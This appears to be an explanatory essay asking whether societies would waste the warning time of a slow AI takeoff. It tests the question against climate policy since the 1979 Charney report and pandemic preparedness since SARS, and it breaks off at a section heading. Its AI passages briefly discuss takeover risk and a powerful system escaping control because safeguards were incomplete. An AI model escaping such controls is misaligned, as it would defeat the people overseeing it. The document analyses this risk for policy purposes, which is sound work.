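# Whether societies use long warning periods: climate change and pandemic preparedness as tests

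## What is the argument about wasted warning time?

Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence disagree about how quickly AI will go from useful to overwhelming, a transition they call takeoff. If takeoff is slow, AI will have large, visible effects for years before anyone builds the most dangerous systems. Many people find this reassuring because governments, companies and scientists would have time to respond. Others answer that climate change and pandemics also came with decades of warning, and that governments wasted most of that time. They expect that people would also waste the time a slow takeoff gave them.

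That answer relies on history. Testing it means examining how governments responded to warnings about the climate, pandemics, the ozone layer, acid rain, leaded petrol and asteroids, and whether AI is similar enough to those dangers for the comparison to hold.

### What counts as slow

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used "takeoff" for the transition from human-level AI to AI far beyond it. Bostrom called takeoff slow if it lasted decades or centuries, moderate if it lasted months or years, and fast if it lasted minutes to days. In 2018, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed an economic test, under which takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. (Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before the first two-year doubling.) In general terms, slow takeoff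 means transformative AI arrives gradually, over years, with large visible effects before the most dangerous systems exist.

"Slow" is relative here. An economy that grows by 3 percent a year doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, and doubling in one year requires 100 percent. Christiano's scenario still continues an old pattern, in which a gentler acceleration comes before each sharper one. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) checked the pattern against estimates of world output since 10,000 BC and found only two apparent exceptions. One was between 4,000 and 3,000 BC. The other was between 10,000 and 4,000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture, a period with sparse records.

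A takeoff can pass this test and still leave little time. A simple model in the LessWrong discussion *A slow takeoff might still look fast* adds AI output to human output and triples the AI part every year. One year before the two are equal, AI produces a third as much as humans do. Two years before, it produces a ninth as much, and four years before, about one eightieth. With a little human growth, total output doubles over the four years before AI matches humans, and doubles again in the year after. This meets Christiano's condition, yet two years before AI matched human production, it accounted for only a tenth of the world economy.

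Other measures give similarly short spans. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Tom Davidson estimated the time from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. Davidson put the chance that this takes less than one year at about 25 percent, less than three years at about 50 percent and less than ten years at about 80 percent, but warned that the numbers were not robust. By these measures, AI would probably give much less warning than the decades the world had for climate change. A society that wasted thirty years may do worse with three, though a short deadline may also help people focus.

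### Why gradual arrival seems safer

The case for a slow takeoff begins with the idea that it lets developers learn by trial and error, as OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, explains in *How we think about safety and alignment*. If AI jumped from solving toy problems to solving world-changing ones, developers could only rehearse for the jump. If it improves step by step, they can learn from each system how to make the next one safe, and society can adapt along the way.

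*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, a reconstruction of OpenAI's strategy by two outsiders who do not fully accept it, describes how people could use the time a slow takeoff would give them. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most mental work.) Companies and governments could coordinate once the danger had become clear. Legislators, who tend to respond to what they can see, would have time to draft, approve and implement rules. Safety researchers could experiment on very powerful systems, which they can only speculate about today. From this, the two outsiders conclude that a month during takeoff is worth more than a month before it, so it can make sense to reach AGI sooner if that slows the final passage. This reasoning holds only if people use the extra time during takeoff.

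Proposals to slow AI down make the same assumption. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040 so that the world is ready for it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Those fourteen years would make the world ready only if people used them to prepare.

### Krakovna's essay

In the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, questioned the assumption that societies would make good use of the extra time in a slow AI takeoff. *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020) names three benefits that people expect from a slow takeoff: the chance to learn from experience, to act on warning signs, and to reach a timely consensus that the problem is serious. Krakovna argued that the pandemic had offered all three and that most of the world's institutions took advantage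 of none.

For AI, learning from experience would mean that institutions deal with the faults of weaker systems and apply the lessons to stronger ones. The parallel for COVID-19 is SARS, a disease caused by a related coronavirus, which spread in 2003 without taking hold worldwide. Governments learned from SARS, but the lessons transferred badly because COVID-19 had different properties, such as transmission by people without symptoms. (Krakovna also lists higher virulence, which is wrong if it means deadliness, since SARS killed a much larger share of its known patients.) Krakovna suggested that general AI may likewise differ from earlier systems in ways that defeat the safeguards built for them.

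Experts had said for many years that a coronavirus outbreak was likely, but most governments did not stock up on medical supplies. Then, while the epidemic was spreading in China, Western countries had at least a month to buy protective equipment and build testing capacity, and most did not. Krakovna saw this as a bad sign, since the precautions were cheap and the risk was tangible and widely recognised. The risk from general AI is less tangible and less well understood. The years of expert warnings are a better analogy for an AI takeoff that lasts years than the month of notice, which resembles a much faster takeoff.

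Consensus also came late. In March 2020 people were still dismissing the virus as overblown and "just like the flu". Anyone who wanted to act in time had to act before most people agreed and risked looking hysterical, while those who played down the danger looked prudent. Krakovna expected the same with AI, partly because people tend to decide after each advance that it was not real AI. Agreement that general AI is important might therefore form only once it has arrived.

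Krakovna concluded that a slow takeoff might not be much safer than a fast one if the world still has institutions no better than today's when general AI is built. The upheaval of a slow takeoff might replace weak institutions with better ones, or it might break the old ones faster than new ones could form. Krakovna labelled the essay "fairly speculative". In a later comment, Krakovna added further failures, including British hesitation over a lockdown against the Alpha variant, but also saw some grounds for hope because governments seemed to respond faster to Omicron than they had to the original virus. Other researchers have replied that a pandemic is a poor model for a slow takeoff.

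### The argument in steps

Krakovna reasoned from one pandemic, but the argument has a general form.

1. Dangers that develop slowly give warning before the main harm arrives.
2. Societies have left past warnings of this kind largely unused.
3. A slow AI takeoff resembles those past dangers in the respects that mattered.
4. Societies would therefore largely waste the extra time that a slow takeoff provides.

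Claim 4 is stronger than anything in Krakovna's essay, which leaves room for institutions to improve. It removes one reason to find a slow takeoff reassuring, but it does not make a fast takeoff preferable.

Premise 1 could be false for AI, even though it sounds like a truism. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of the gradual view, replied to Christiano that growth might stay near 5 percent a year until catastrophe. There could also be warning signs that few people can see. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a scenario in which capabilities rise quickly inside laboratories and spread slowly outside them, so outsiders learn little until companies decide to deploy. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that AI is beginning to speed up its own development, which shortens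 the time between breakthroughs. Evidence on this premise comes from what outsiders can observe of AI progress and from how often visible harm in other fields has come early enough to serve as a useful warning.

The argument depends mostly on premise 2, which different authors support with different cases. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joe Carlsmith used climate change, which was still getting worse more than thirty years after scientists had largely agreed on it in the 1980s. In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute used the aftermath of COVID-19. He called pandemic policy a practice run for AI and judged that advocates had achieved "approximately nothing", since governments went on funding experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Commenters offered counterexamples, including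 the repair of the Y2K computer bug and the tracking of asteroids.

When governments avert a danger in time, no disaster follows, so the examples that come to mind first tend to be failures. The ozone layer, acid rain, leaded petrol and asteroids therefore matter as much to this premise as climate change and pandemics do, because they are places to look for warnings that people acted on.

Whether AI resembles the past dangers (premise 3) depends on what caused governments' past failures and how many of those causes apply to AI. Possible causes include free-riding, where each country leaves others to pay for protection it enjoys anyway; efforts by tobacco and fossil fuel companies to make settled findings look unsettled; and the lack of an official body to say what scientists know. Soares thought AI was by far the harder case, because a small group of researchers defends risky virus experiments,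 while enormous economic forces favour rushing ahead with AI. Carlsmith noted that harm from AI might be more immediate and easier to attribute than harm from carbon emissions, which should make it easier to act on. More direct evidence is also accumulating from how governments and companies have responded to existing warnings about AI.

Someone can accept all three premises and still resist the conclusion, because a society may do little for most of a warning period and then move very fast, as the developers of COVID-19 vaccines did. How much lost time a late effort can make up is a separate empirical question. Carlsmith, though pessimistic about the climate, expected serious AI failures to lead to recalls, laws and perhaps international agreements, and thought these could well be enough to avert catastrophe.

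### Five steps in using a warning

A warning can go unused in several ways. To use it, a society has to notice the danger, believe the warning, decide on a response, carry it out and sustain it after attention has moved on.

During the pandemic, responses got through some of these steps and stalled at others. Experts noticed the danger of a coronavirus outbreak years ahead, but belief lagged into March 2020. The United States failed at deciding after the pandemic had struck, when $30 billion for preparedness was dropped from President Biden's Build Back Better plan. Canada and Britain did decide to act on Omicron, but the variant was already spreading at home by the time their travel bans took effect. Sustaining a response is the least visible step. In AI, for example, some rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. As the *International AI Safety Report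 2026* (2026) points out, developers can now improve a model by using more computation when it runs, so a threshold that made sense when regulators wrote it may no longer cover the systems it was meant for.

Extra time helps with some steps more than others. Drafting a law is slow, and another two years may be enough to finish it. But if a government has considered a measure and rejected it because an industry objects, two more years may change nothing. The argument about wasted time is therefore stronger when a response is blocked than when it is merely slow.

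Even a government that is willing to act can be too slow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation usually takes years. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) compares the interval between consequential changes in deployed AI with the time needed to assess each change and respond adequately. When the interval is shorter than the response time, the next change arrives before society has responded to the last one. Safeguards may still be adequate if existing restrictions already cover the new behaviour, or if developers hold a system back until controls are ready.

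### Four dates and two standards

Cases as different as leaded petrol and pandemics need a common yardstick. Four dates supply one:

- the first credible warning by experts;
- the first binding measure, meaning one that obliges somebody to do something;
- the first measure adequate to the goal that governments had set themselves;
- the peak of the harm, or of its cause.

The gap between the warning and the first binding measure shows how long governments took to act at all. The further gap before an adequate measure shows whether the first was a token law, too weak to matter. The peak is a physical check on the other three, since emissions may keep rising despite an impressive treaty. The warning period is the total time available, from the first credible warning to the date after which nobody can prevent the main harm.

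A critic can make any delay look longer by choosing an earlier starting date. Carlsmith's short history of climate change includes three possible dates, spanning almost a century: the first calculation of the greenhouse effect in 1896, the attention of governments in the late 1960s, and the scientific consensus of the 1980s. The fairer starting point is when experts first said publicly that serious harm was likely, since a calculation of a physical effect is not yet a warning.

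The date of a response reveals little about how much good it did. A response can be judged against its goal or against the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without it, and the two standards can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose a country promises to cut a pollutant by 80 percent and manages 30 percent, but emissions would have doubled without any policy. The country fell far short of its goal, yet its emissions are 65 percent lower than they would have been. The dispute over Soares's "approximately nothing" involves the same two standards. The $30 billion was lost, but one commenter pointed to sums of $0.5 billion and $2 billion that seemed to have gone through.

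Judging efforts only against their stated goals makes ambitious promises look like failures and rewards governments that promise little. Comparing the results with what would have happened otherwise is hard, and it makes any effort that was better than none look good. How much a partial success is worth also depends on the danger. Each tonne of carbon dioxide kept out of the air reduces the damage a little, so two thirds of a climate policy is worth a good deal. Two thirds of the precautions needed to keep control of a powerful AI system may be worth much less if the missing third is what lets it escape.

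## Has the response to climate change failed?

Climate change is the most commonly cited example of a wasted warning. The response has failed by the goal governments set themselves, since warming will pass 1.5°C and existing policies would not keep it below 2°C. It looks better compared with doing nothing, because emissions are growing more slowly than before and forecasts of warming have fallen. How far governments fell short of what was worth doing depends on how economists value harm to future generations, but even the most lenient economists recommended more than governments did.

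### The warnings, 1965 to 1990

In 1965 a panel of scientists told US President Lyndon Johnson that burning coal, oil and gas would raise the amount of carbon dioxide in the air by nearly a quarter by 2000. The panel thought this might change the climate markedly and could harm people. It proposed studying ways to offset the warming, such as scattering reflective particles over the oceans, but did not suggest burning less fuel.

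In 1979 a US National Academy of Sciences group led by the meteorologist Jule Charney examined existing climate models and estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the world by about 3°C, give or take 1.5°C. The central estimate is still 3°C. Verner Suomi warned in the foreword that the oceans would delay the warming and so hide it, which meant that "a wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late."

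Politicians began to pay attention in June 1988, when the NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee he was 99 percent confident that the warming was not a chance fluctuation. In 1990 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which governments had set up to assess the science, published its first report. It projected warming of about 0.3°C a decade if emissions were not controlled. It also calculated that holding carbon dioxide at its 1990 concentration would require an immediate cut in emissions of more than 60 percent. Governments therefore knew from 1990 roughly how large a response was needed.

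The Charney report is a better start for the warning period than the 1965 panel, which described harm as possible rather than likely, although Charney's group left the consequences for society to others. Starting with the IPCC in 1990 would shorten the delays that follow by eleven years.

### The treaties, 1992 to 2015

At the 1992 Rio summit, governments agreed on a framework convention to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate. It required countries to report their emissions but not to cut them, and industrialised countries agreed only to aim for a return to their 1990 levels by 2000.

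The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set the first binding international limits on greenhouse gas emissions. It required industrialised countries to bring their combined emissions about 5 percent below the 1990 level in the years 2008 to 2012. Developing countries, including China, had no limits. The United States signed but never ratified, and the protocol took effect only in 2005. The countries that stayed in met their targets, some by buying credits abroad. But in Russia and much of eastern Europe, the collapse of Soviet industry had cut emissions below the targets before anyone signed, and world emissions kept rising.

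Negotiators reversed the earlier approach in the Paris Agreement of 2015. Each country writes its own pledge and must renew it every five years, but has no legal duty to fulfil it. Negotiators accepted this weakness so that more countries would join, and nearly every country did. The shared goal is to hold warming well below 2°C above the pre-industrial level and to try to limit it to 1.5°C.

| | Climate change | Years after 1979 |
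|---|---|---|
| First credible warning | Charney report, 1979 | 0 |
| First binding measure | Kyoto Protocol, 1997 (in force 2005) | 18 (26) |
| First adequate measure | None so far | 47 and counting |
| Peak of the cause | Not yet: total carbon dioxide emissions at a record in 2026 | 47 and counting |

A few countries acted sooner on their own. Finland began taxing carbon in 1990, and Norway and Sweden followed in 1991. Governments took seven years after the IPCC's first report to agree on the Kyoto Protocol, which is not slow by the standards of international law, but they have not agreed to enough in the three decades since.

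### Measured against the goal

Each year the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares what countries are doing with what the Paris goal requires. The 2026 edition, *The point of return*, came out in October and concluded that exceeding 1.5°C is now "imminent and unavoidable". Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026) reprints much of its summary. The limit refers to an average over decades, so a single hot year does not break it, but UNEP no longer finds any feasible path that keeps the average within 0.1°C of the limit.

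In 2025 the world emitted greenhouse gases equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, give or take 5.5 billion. UNEP converts methane and other gases into the amount of carbon dioxide that would warm the planet as much. The total was 0.1 billion tonnes less than in 2024, a difference far too small to show that emissions fell. Emissions from fossil fuels rose, but emissions from land fell enough to offset the increase, partly because fewer forests burned. Over the past decade 63 countries reduced their emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 countries increased theirs by 7.2 billion.

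UNEP's best-known figures are its projections of warming by 2100, and each one assumes something different about what governments will do.

- About 2.8°C if governments carry on with the policies they have now, neither strengthening nor repealing them.
- About 2.6°C if countries also deliver their latest pledges in full, as Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026) reported.
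- About 2.1°C in the most optimistic case, where countries meet every pledge and every promise to reach net zero, according to the climate scientist and UNEP author Joeri Rogelj (2026).

UNEP normally gives the level that warming has a two-in-three chance of staying below, so these figures are somewhat higher than a middle estimate. That may partly explain why the Energy Transitions Commission's *Energy Transition Monitor 2026* (2026) puts the world on a path to about 2.5°C. All these projections require a guess about the policies of governments that will take office decades from now.

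Returning to 1.5°C by 2100 remains possible in theory. In UNEP's scenario with the lowest overshoot, warming probably peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C and then has about an even chance of returning to 1.5°C by the end of the century. The scenario assumes stringent emissions cuts starting in 2025, which did not happen. Emissions would have to fall 18 percent below the 2025 level by 2030 and 45 percent below it by 2035. The new pledges, if fully carried out, would cut them by 5 to 8 percent by 2030 and 11 to 15 percent by 2035. The scenario also requires removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air, more than eight years of fossil emissions at today's rate. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) estimates that removal methods other than tree planting and similar approaches now offset less than 30 minutes' worth of a year's fossil emissions.

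UNEP puts the 2035 gap between pledged emissions and the 1.5°C path at 16 billion tonnes. Under the previous year's benchmark, it would have been 25 billion. The gap is smaller because UNEP had to replace a path that was no longer achievable with an easier one that leads to a higher peak temperature. Rogelj warned against reading the smaller gap as good news.

The warning period for 1.5°C has therefore ended, 47 years after the Charney report. The warning periods for 2°C and 3°C continue, so climate change has no single date after which the main harm is unavoidable.

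### Measured against doing nothing

Nobody can observe what would have happened if governments had ignored the warnings, so the nearest substitute is to compare forecasts from about 2015 with those of today. UNEP's *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections* puts expected warming at 3 to 3.5°C when governments adopted the Paris Agreement and at 2.8°C under current policies. If 2°C is taken as the outer limit of the Paris goal, the forecast has moved between a fifth and a half of the way there in about ten years.

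Some of that improvement came only from changes in how the forecasts are calculated. The 2025 edition of UNEP's report lowered the current-policy figure from 3.1°C to 2.8°C in one year, but changes of method accounted for 0.1°C of the drop, according to the abstract in the University of Oxford's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025). Forecasts can also fall because economies grow more slowly than expected, which has nothing to do with climate policy.

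Growth in actual emissions has also slowed, from 1.7 percent a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8 percent a year since 2016. Had the old rate continued, emissions in 2025 would have been close to 64 billion tonnes, about 9 percent higher than they were. This gap overstates the effect of policy, because the later decade includes a pandemic and a slowdown in Chinese construction. The IPCC's 2022 report on reducing emissions gives two more direct estimates. Adding up studies of individual taxes and regulations gave savings of at least 1.8 billion tonnes a year. A statistical comparison of countries with many climate laws and countries with few gave savings of 5.9 billion tonnes for 2016, or about a tenth of world emissions. By either estimate, climate policy kept emissions lower than they would have been, but by far too little to stop their growth.

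The largest surprise has been in electricity, where, according to UNEP, solar and wind power have grown faster since 2015 than even the most optimistic forecasts predicted. In 2025 renewable sources overtook coal as the world's largest source of electricity, according to figures from the think tank Ember reported in Lempriere's *Clean energy pushes fossil-fuel power into reverse for ‘first time ever’* (2026). The Rhodium Group's *Rhodium Climate Outlook 2026* (2026) reports that renewables also made up 86 percent of new generating capacity that year, and that one new car in four was electric.

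Electricity is only part of the energy people use, however. Renewables met 99 percent of the growth in electricity demand in 2025, but clean power met only about 40 percent of the growth in total energy demand, by the Energy Transitions Commission's count. The Global Carbon Project, which includes the effect of electric vehicles, puts the share at about two thirds. By both measures, energy demand is still growing faster than clean technology can cover, and fossil fuels supply the rest.

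### The dip of 2026

In November 2026 the Global Carbon Project, an international team that tallies the world's carbon emissions each year, projected that carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and cement would fall by 0.4 percent in 2026, to 38.2 billion tonnes. (UNEP's total is larger because it covers other gases and emissions from land.) The fall is uncertain, as Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) gives a range from a 1.5 percent drop to a 0.6 percent rise. Total carbon dioxide emissions, including those from deforestation and fires, rose from 42.8 to a record 43.3 billion tonnes because a strong El Niño dried out South-East Asia and its peatlands burned. If land emissions had stayed at their 2025 level, the total would have fallen slightly.

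The Iran war explains most, and probably all, of the dip in fossil emissions. The war closed the Strait of Hormuz to most oil shipping and drove up prices. Emissions from oil fell by 1.9 percent, while those from coal rose by 0.6 percent. Oil produces about a third of fossil carbon dioxide, so the drop in oil emissions alone cut the total by roughly 0.6 percent, more than the whole net decline. In ABC News' *Heat-trapping carbon pollution drops, but scientists cite Iran war* (2026), Glen Peters, one of the project's scientists, said that a shift to clean energy would have made oil emissions level off slowly and then decline. Instead, they were still rising in 2026 until they suddenly dropped.

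The Global Carbon Project does not say exactly how much of the fall in emissions the war caused, but forecasts from before and after its outbreak allow a rough calculation. *Global fossil-fuel emissions set to fall in 2026 amid Hormuz crisis* (Evans, 2026) reports that in January the International Energy Agency expected oil demand to grow by 930,000 barrels a day in 2026, but by September it expected a fall of 2.5 million. The forecast for gas went from growth of 2 percent to a fall of 0.6 percent, and the one for coal from a small decline to growth of 1.2 percent, partly because gas had become expensive. If all three fuels had followed the earlier forecasts, fossil emissions would have risen by roughly half a percent. This suggests that emissions would not have fallen without the war. It is only an indication, because other conditions also changed during the year, including the El Niño,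 which reduced hydropower.

Before 2026, world fossil emissions had fallen only twice this century, in the recession of 2009 and the pandemic of 2020, and both times they recovered. Experts disagree about whether 2026 will be different. Niklas Höhne of the NewClimate Institute told ABC News that the switch to electric vehicles is permanent and that the peak is near or already here. Malte Meinshausen of the University of Melbourne expected oil producers outside the Gulf to spend their windfall on looking for more oil.

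### Who made solar power cheap?

The cost of electricity from new large solar plants fell by about 90 percent between 2010 and 2023, according to the International Renewable Energy Agency. Optimists treat this as proof that governments acted on the climate warning. Whether it is depends on why governments paid for solar power when it was still expensive.

Most of the early money for solar power was not meant to address climate change. The engineers at Bell Labs who built the first practical silicon solar cell in 1954 wanted to power telephone equipment in remote places, and the first important customers built satellites. After the oil crisis of 1973, the United States and Japan funded solar research in order to import less oil. Ronald Reagan's administration then cut the American programme in the 1980s, soon after the Charney report.

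Germany's Renewable Energy Sources Act of 2000 was different because it named climate protection as a purpose. The law required grid companies to buy solar electricity at a fixed price for twenty years. This feed-in tariff was initially about 51 euro cents per kilowatt-hour, several times the price of ordinary electricity, and customers paid the difference through their bills. Households could work out in advance what rooftop panels would earn, and banks could lend against that income. Demand soared and manufacturers built bigger factories, while the tariff for new installations fell as costs did. Motives were still mixed, since the Greens in the governing coalition also wanted to replace nuclear power and their partners hoped for jobs.

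Many of the panels on German roofs came from China. Local governments there offered manufacturers cheap land and credit because they wanted jobs and exports. When European governments cut their subsidies after the financial crisis, Chinese factories had too few customers, and in 2011 the national government introduced a feed-in tariff, partly to keep them busy. Dirty air and dependence on imported fuel later strengthened the case for supporting solar power. Climate change was a lesser consideration during the years when Chinese firms brought the price down most.

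In a 2018 study, Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik of MIT attributed about 60 percent of the fall in the cost of solar modules between 1980 and 2012 to policies that enlarged the market, such as feed-in tariffs, and much of the rest to publicly funded research. So the fall was not luck, and private firms would not have brought the price down so far by themselves. But the estimate includes every policy that created demand, including any adopted for reasons other than climate change.

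The climate warning deserves part of the credit for cheap solar power. It helped persuade German voters to overpay for solar power when hardly anyone else would, and their demand created a market for Chinese manufacturers supported by industrial policy. Nobody planned this result, and forecasters did not predict it. But the German law came 21 years after the Charney report. Costs fall as manufacturers produce more panels, so a similar law in the 1980s might have made solar power cheap much sooner.

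### What delay has cost

Economists judge how much it was worth cutting emissions by comparing the cost of the cuts with the harm avoided. Their answers depend heavily on the discount rate, the percentage by which they reduce the value of a harm for each year it lies in the future.

Nicholas Stern's 2006 review for the British government used a low discount rate. Stern estimated that strong action would cost about 1 percent of world output a year, and inaction the equivalent of 5 to 20 percent. William Nordhaus, who won a Nobel prize for this kind of modelling, used higher rates and recommended starting gently. In one version of Nordhaus's model from the 2010s, costs and benefits balanced best at about 3.5°C of warming by 2100. A recent revision with Lint Barrage lowered that to 2.6–2.7°C. A 2020 study by Martin Hänsel and colleagues updated the model's climate science and damage estimates,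 used discount rates recommended by surveyed experts, and found that staying below 2°C was worth the cost.

On the Barrage and Nordhaus figures, today's policies lead to a world only slightly hotter than the ideal one. That is the most favourable verdict on the response in mainstream economics, and there are reasons to distrust it. It is hard to price collapsing ice sheets, or crop failures in several regions at once, in models of this type. Governments also did too little even by the standard of the economists who asked for least. The early Nordhaus models supported a worldwide carbon tax from the 1990s, starting at a few dollars a tonne and rising, but most of the world's emissions still carry no such price.

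Fewer studies estimate the cost of delay itself. In 2014 President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers reviewed 16 modelling studies and found that each decade of delay raised the cost of reaching a given climate target by about 40 percent on average. Most of the extra cost arises because countries that start late must cut emissions faster, which means scrapping power stations and factories before they wear out. According to UNEP, countries starting in 2019 had to cut emissions by 5 percent a year to hold warming to about 1.5°C. Starting in 2025, they must cut by 5.7 percent a year, and the outcome still available is worse. Five more years of emissions at the current level would release around 200 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and raise peak warming by about 0.1°C.

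Cheap solar power, by contrast, has made cutting a tonne of emissions from a power station much less expensive than the models of 2014 assumed. Panels became cheap because some countries acted early, so the lower cost doesn't show that waiting was sensible. Solar power might still be expensive if Germany had waited for it to become affordable.

### Antalya and Washington

The 31st UN climate conference, COP31, met in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026, weeks after UNEP had declared the 1.5°C goal lost. It ran two days over and ended without an overall agreement, for the first time since 2009. According to European Parliament Research's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026), oil exporters led by Saudi Arabia, together with Russia, refused any mention of fossil fuels in the final text. More than 130 parties, including the EU, refused any text that did not mention the "transition away from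 fossil fuels", wording that every government had accepted in 2023. Because the conference decides by consensus, a small group was able to stop it from repeating that commitment.

Others blame the EU. In *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, written for the Third World Network, which advocates for developing countries, Chatterjee and Kung (2026) report that many of these countries were ready to accept the text despite its weakness on finance, until the EU threatened to walk out. Both accounts can be true. The conference did settle some lesser matters, and around 80 countries signed a separate pledge to meet 35 percent of their final energy use with electricity by 2035, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). They made the pledge outside the negotiations, so no country could veto it.

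The United States has struggled to sustain its response. In January 2026 it left the Paris Agreement for the second time, and it has announced that it will also leave the 1992 convention. In 2025 Congress voted to end tax credits for electric cars and to phase out those for wind and solar power early. UNEP's 2025 edition projected that pledges would limit warming to 2.3 to 2.5°C. The projection is now 2.6°C, and Rogelj attributes the increase mainly to American policy reversals.

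The effect on emissions so far is harder to see. The United States had the largest increase of any country in 2025, mostly because it burned more coal (The Irish Times, *‘Sobering’: Carbon emissions from oil, gas and coal continue to rise*, 2026). But the Global Carbon Project attributes the rise in coal use to expensive gas and a cold winter, and projects that American emissions will fall by 1.3 percent in 2026. The Energy Transitions Commission judges that federal policy has kept the shift to clean energy from speeding up but has not stopped it.

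### Failure or partial success?

Those who call the response a failure can point out that governments have known the size of the problem since 1990, and that yearly emissions have grown by more than half since then. Anne Olhoff, who co-wrote the UNEP report, says in *Five Facts You Need To Know* (Shah, 2026) that "we've spent decades postponing cuts to emissions and now we're facing the consequences." The only falls in fossil emissions this century came from a recession, a pandemic and a war. The technology that did most to improve the outlook owes a great deal to Chinese industrial policy.

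Those who see a partial success argue that passing 1.5°C would not bring sudden catastrophe, and that a world at 2.8°C, though grim, would be much less so than one at 3.5°C. Most of that drop in projected warming came within ten years. Emissions are falling in 63 countries. UNEP gives the Paris Agreement a key role in lowering the projections and spurring renewable power, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025). A sceptic might reply that cheap solar panels arrived at the same time as the agreement, and that countries pledged more because the panels made pledges cheaper to meet. The agreement and the cheaper panels probably helped each other.

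The two camps agree on most of the numbers but judge the response by different standards. The timing of the response matters more to the argument about wasted warnings than an overall verdict does. Between 1979 and 2000 governments paid for research, held conferences and signed two treaties, but hardly any of this changed what people burned. Nearly everything that has lowered the warming forecasts came later, so "largely unused" is a fair description of the first two decades but too harsh for the years since. The later gains may also prove harder to undo than the treaties. A new president can withdraw a country from the Paris Agreement with a letter, but cannot reverse the fall in solar panel prices in other countries.

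## What was done about pandemic warnings before 2020?

Governments responded to pandemic warnings by agreeing on binding rules, buying stockpiles and rehearsing their responses, but they left much of the work unfinished. Britain and the United States prepared mainly for influenza, and both ran exercises that exposed gaps still open when COVID-19 arrived. South Korea and Taiwan applied what they had learned from earlier coronavirus outbreaks. Scientists had already done much of the research behind the COVID-19 vaccines, which probably saved more lives than any official plan.

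### Six warnings in sixteen years

SARS infected about 8,100 people in 2002 and 2003 and killed 774 of them. *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of Britain's public inquiry into COVID-19, quotes the virologist Philip Mortimer, who warned in 2003 that nobody should assume another outbreak was unlikely or controllable. Mortimer argued that Britain needed laboratories, contact tracers and isolation beds rather than "quick fixes each time an acute threat materialises", and five more warnings followed.

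- H5N1 bird flu spread through poultry in Asia from late 2003. It killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from person to person.
- H1N1 swine flu went around the world in 2009. It killed an estimated 284,000 people, far fewer than experts had feared.
- MERS, another coronavirus, appeared in Saudi Arabia in 2012 and killed about a third of its known patients. In 2015 a single traveller brought it to South Korea, where it spread through hospitals.
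- Ebola killed more than 11,000 people in West Africa between 2013 and 2016, and travellers carried it to Europe and the United States.
- In September 2019 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board's *A World at Risk* (2019) warned that a fast-moving respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people and wipe out nearly 5 percent of the world economy.

The World Bank and the World Health Organization (WHO) set up the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board in 2018 to check how ready the world was for health emergencies. The board described a "cycle of panic and neglect", in which governments spend heavily during an outbreak and lose interest afterwards. At the launch of its first annual report in September 2019, the head of WHO said that "this is not a new message" (WHO, *Global Preparedness Board Annual Report Launch*, 2019). The first cluster of COVID-19 cases was identified in Wuhan about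 three months later.

| | Pandemics | Years after 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| First credible warning | SARS, 2003 | 0 |
| First binding measure | International Health Regulations, 2005 (in force 2007) | 2 (4) |
| First adequate measure | None before COVID-19 | None after 16 years |
| Peak of the harm | COVID-19 deaths, 2021 | 18 |

When the warning period began is again open to dispute. The US Institute of Medicine warned about new infectious diseases in 1992, but SARS was the first sign that a coronavirus could cause a severe epidemic.

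### Rules and stockpiles

The International Health Regulations of 2005 replaced older rules that covered only a few named diseases, such as cholera and yellow fever. Under the new rules, 196 countries must develop the ability to detect outbreaks and must tell the WHO about any that might cross borders. Governments agreed on these rules only two years after SARS, much faster than they agreed on limits for greenhouse gases.

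Compliance was poor. The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board found that only a third of countries had the required capacities by 2018, although the original deadline was 2012. By 2019, 59 countries had written national action plans, but none had fully funded its plan. The WHO cannot penalise a government that ignores the rules. Hallett points out that a country which reports an outbreak promptly risks economic damage and stigma.

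Most of the other preparation concerned influenza. President George W. Bush asked Congress for $7.1 billion in 2005, when H5N1 was spreading, and received most of it. Rich countries stockpiled antiviral drugs and masks. WHO members agreed on a system for sharing flu viruses and vaccines. By 2019, manufacturers had promised under this system to supply more than 400 million doses of vaccine in a pandemic. The world's capacity to produce flu vaccine rose to an estimated 6.4 billion doses.

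Flu vaccines and flu drugs do not work against coronaviruses, but masks and a good laboratory network do. By 2019 the international flu surveillance system had 151 laboratories in 115 countries, which had also helped identify SARS and MERS.

### Britain's "wrong pandemic"

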